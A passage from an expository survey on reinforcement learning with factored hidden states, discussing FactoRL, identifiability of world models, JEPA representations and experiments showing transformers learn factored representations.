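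*Provable Rich Observation Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Latent States* (Misra, Liu and colleagues, 2021) deals with states that are both hidden and factored. Its algorithm, FactoRL, needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the number of hidden factors, d, and depends only very weakly on the size of the observation space. FactoRL assumes that each component of the observation, such as a pixel, reflects just one hidden factor, and that the components reflecting a factor together reveal its value. It also assumes a limit on how many parents each factor has, and the power of d in the sample bound grows with that limit.

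The algorithm works forwards through the episode. At each step it does the following:

1. Group the pixels that belong to the same factor.
2. Learn a decoder for each group, which turns its pixels into the factor's value.
3. Estimate the parents and local tables of the decoded factors.
4. Use a planner to find policies that reach the various combinations of values of a few factors, so that the next round has data on all of them.

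The first two steps use noise-contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial mixtures. Suppose two pixels both show the lamp of machine 4, all ten machines were up a moment ago, and the administrator did nothing. In a real image the two pixels always match. If the learner takes the second pixel from another image, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Mismatches occur only in mixtures, so the best classifier is right 59% of the time when half the examples are mixtures. If the second pixel shows the lamp of machine 7 instead, the real pairs also match 82% of the time, so no classifier can do better than chance.

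This comparison has to hold the previous state roughly fixed, because over longer periods all the machines become correlated.

To learn a decoder, the algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from ones in which the group's next pixels come from elsewhere. The classifier receives those pixels only through a function with a few possible outputs. The factor's value is the most useful information this function can output, so the trained function serves as the decoder.

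The guarantee of polynomial running time assumes an efficient planner, which doesn't exist for every factored MDP. The assumption about pixels is also restrictive, because in an image of the Taxi problem the same pixel can show the taxi at one step and a passenger at another. ACF avoids this assumption by working with whole images, but it has no sample bound.

If observations don't reveal the hidden state at all, even unlimited data may not determine the transition probabilities. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems with different transition probabilities whose observations have the same distribution under any sequence of actions.

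### Do trained networks find the factors unprompted?

Most neural networks that model an environment have no objective that favours separate factors. A popular design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, maps each observation to a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list instead of the next observation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses a version that also pushes these numbers towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. If the true variables are Gaussian, this version recovers them up to a linear function. *DSReg* (2026) warns that such a representation can contain the complete state and still spread every physical factor over many learned variables. This makes it unsuitable for methods that rely on each variable having few parents, although a planner can still use it.

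Even recovering the complete state depends on the data. In an experiment with a simulated arm, Reacher, the first of these papers found that the guarantee held when random motion covered the states evenly but failed under a goal-directed policy, which kept the arm in a small part of the state space.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions for linear systems that an agent controls. The learner can recover the state up to a rotation or reflection if the margin

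$$\lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2$$

is positive, where R is the covariance of the part of the next state that the current state and action predict, and λ denotes its smallest and largest eigenvalues. The true variables have variance 1. If they follow z' = 0.9z and z' = 0.5z plus noise, R has eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.25, and the margin is 0.25 − 0.66 = −0.41. The square of the slow variable is easier to predict than the fast variable itself, so a network with room for two numbers may keep the wrong one. If both variables follow z' = 0.9z, the margin is positive, but then no data can reveal the axes.

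To learn what actions do, the learner also needs actions that vary when the state is held fixed, which the thermostat's log lacked.

The most direct evidence that networks can find factors without help comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in artificial sequences. Five hidden processes running in parallel generated each sequence. At each step, three of them emitted one of three symbols and the other two emitted one of four. Each combination of the five symbols had its own token, for a total of 3³ × 4² = 432, and the network saw only that token. The token's number didn't indicate which symbols it represented.

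To predict well, the network has to track what the past reveals about each of the five processes. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state whose entries are normalised, which leaves two dimensions. Tracking the processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while representing all their combinations jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. When the processes were independent, 11 dimensions of the trained network's internal activity accounted for 95% of its variation, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own roughly two-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

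The networks in the main experiments were only 120 numbers wide, too narrow for the joint representation. Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a width of 480 and got similar results, so the narrow width doesn't explain the factoring.

They then made the factored representation inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. For example, suppose two hidden coins are fair, and a token reports both correctly half the time and is random otherwise. If the token reports two heads, the probability of two heads is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each coin separately has a 0.75 chance of being heads, so treating them as independent would give only 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Beliefs about the coins become dependent because the token is informative about either both or neither.

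At every noise level, the networks first settled on about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise they later used more dimensions, which improved their predictions, but with 20% random tokens they stayed close to the factored size. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards factoring. It could also reflect a general tendency to learn low-dimensional solutions first, since networks trained on the independent processes used even fewer dimensions early in training than factoring requires. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, gave similar results, though less clear ones, especially when the networks were wider.

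The tasks favoured factoring in other ways. Every clean token carried a symbol from every process, and each process's predictive state corresponded exactly to the probabilities of its next symbol. The training objective therefore directly rewarded the network for tracking each process. In a video, by contrast, a factor may stay hidden for a long time or affect only a few pixels.

The result is also weaker than recovering individual variables, because a two-dimensional subspace identifies a whole process and any pair of axes within it would serve equally well. Shai and colleagues found these subspaces by varying one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, which they could do only because they had built the processes themselves. They note that finding such subspaces without this knowledge will need new tools. The sequences also contained no actions or rewards, so the experiments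 didn't test whether a learner could use the subspaces to plan with less data.
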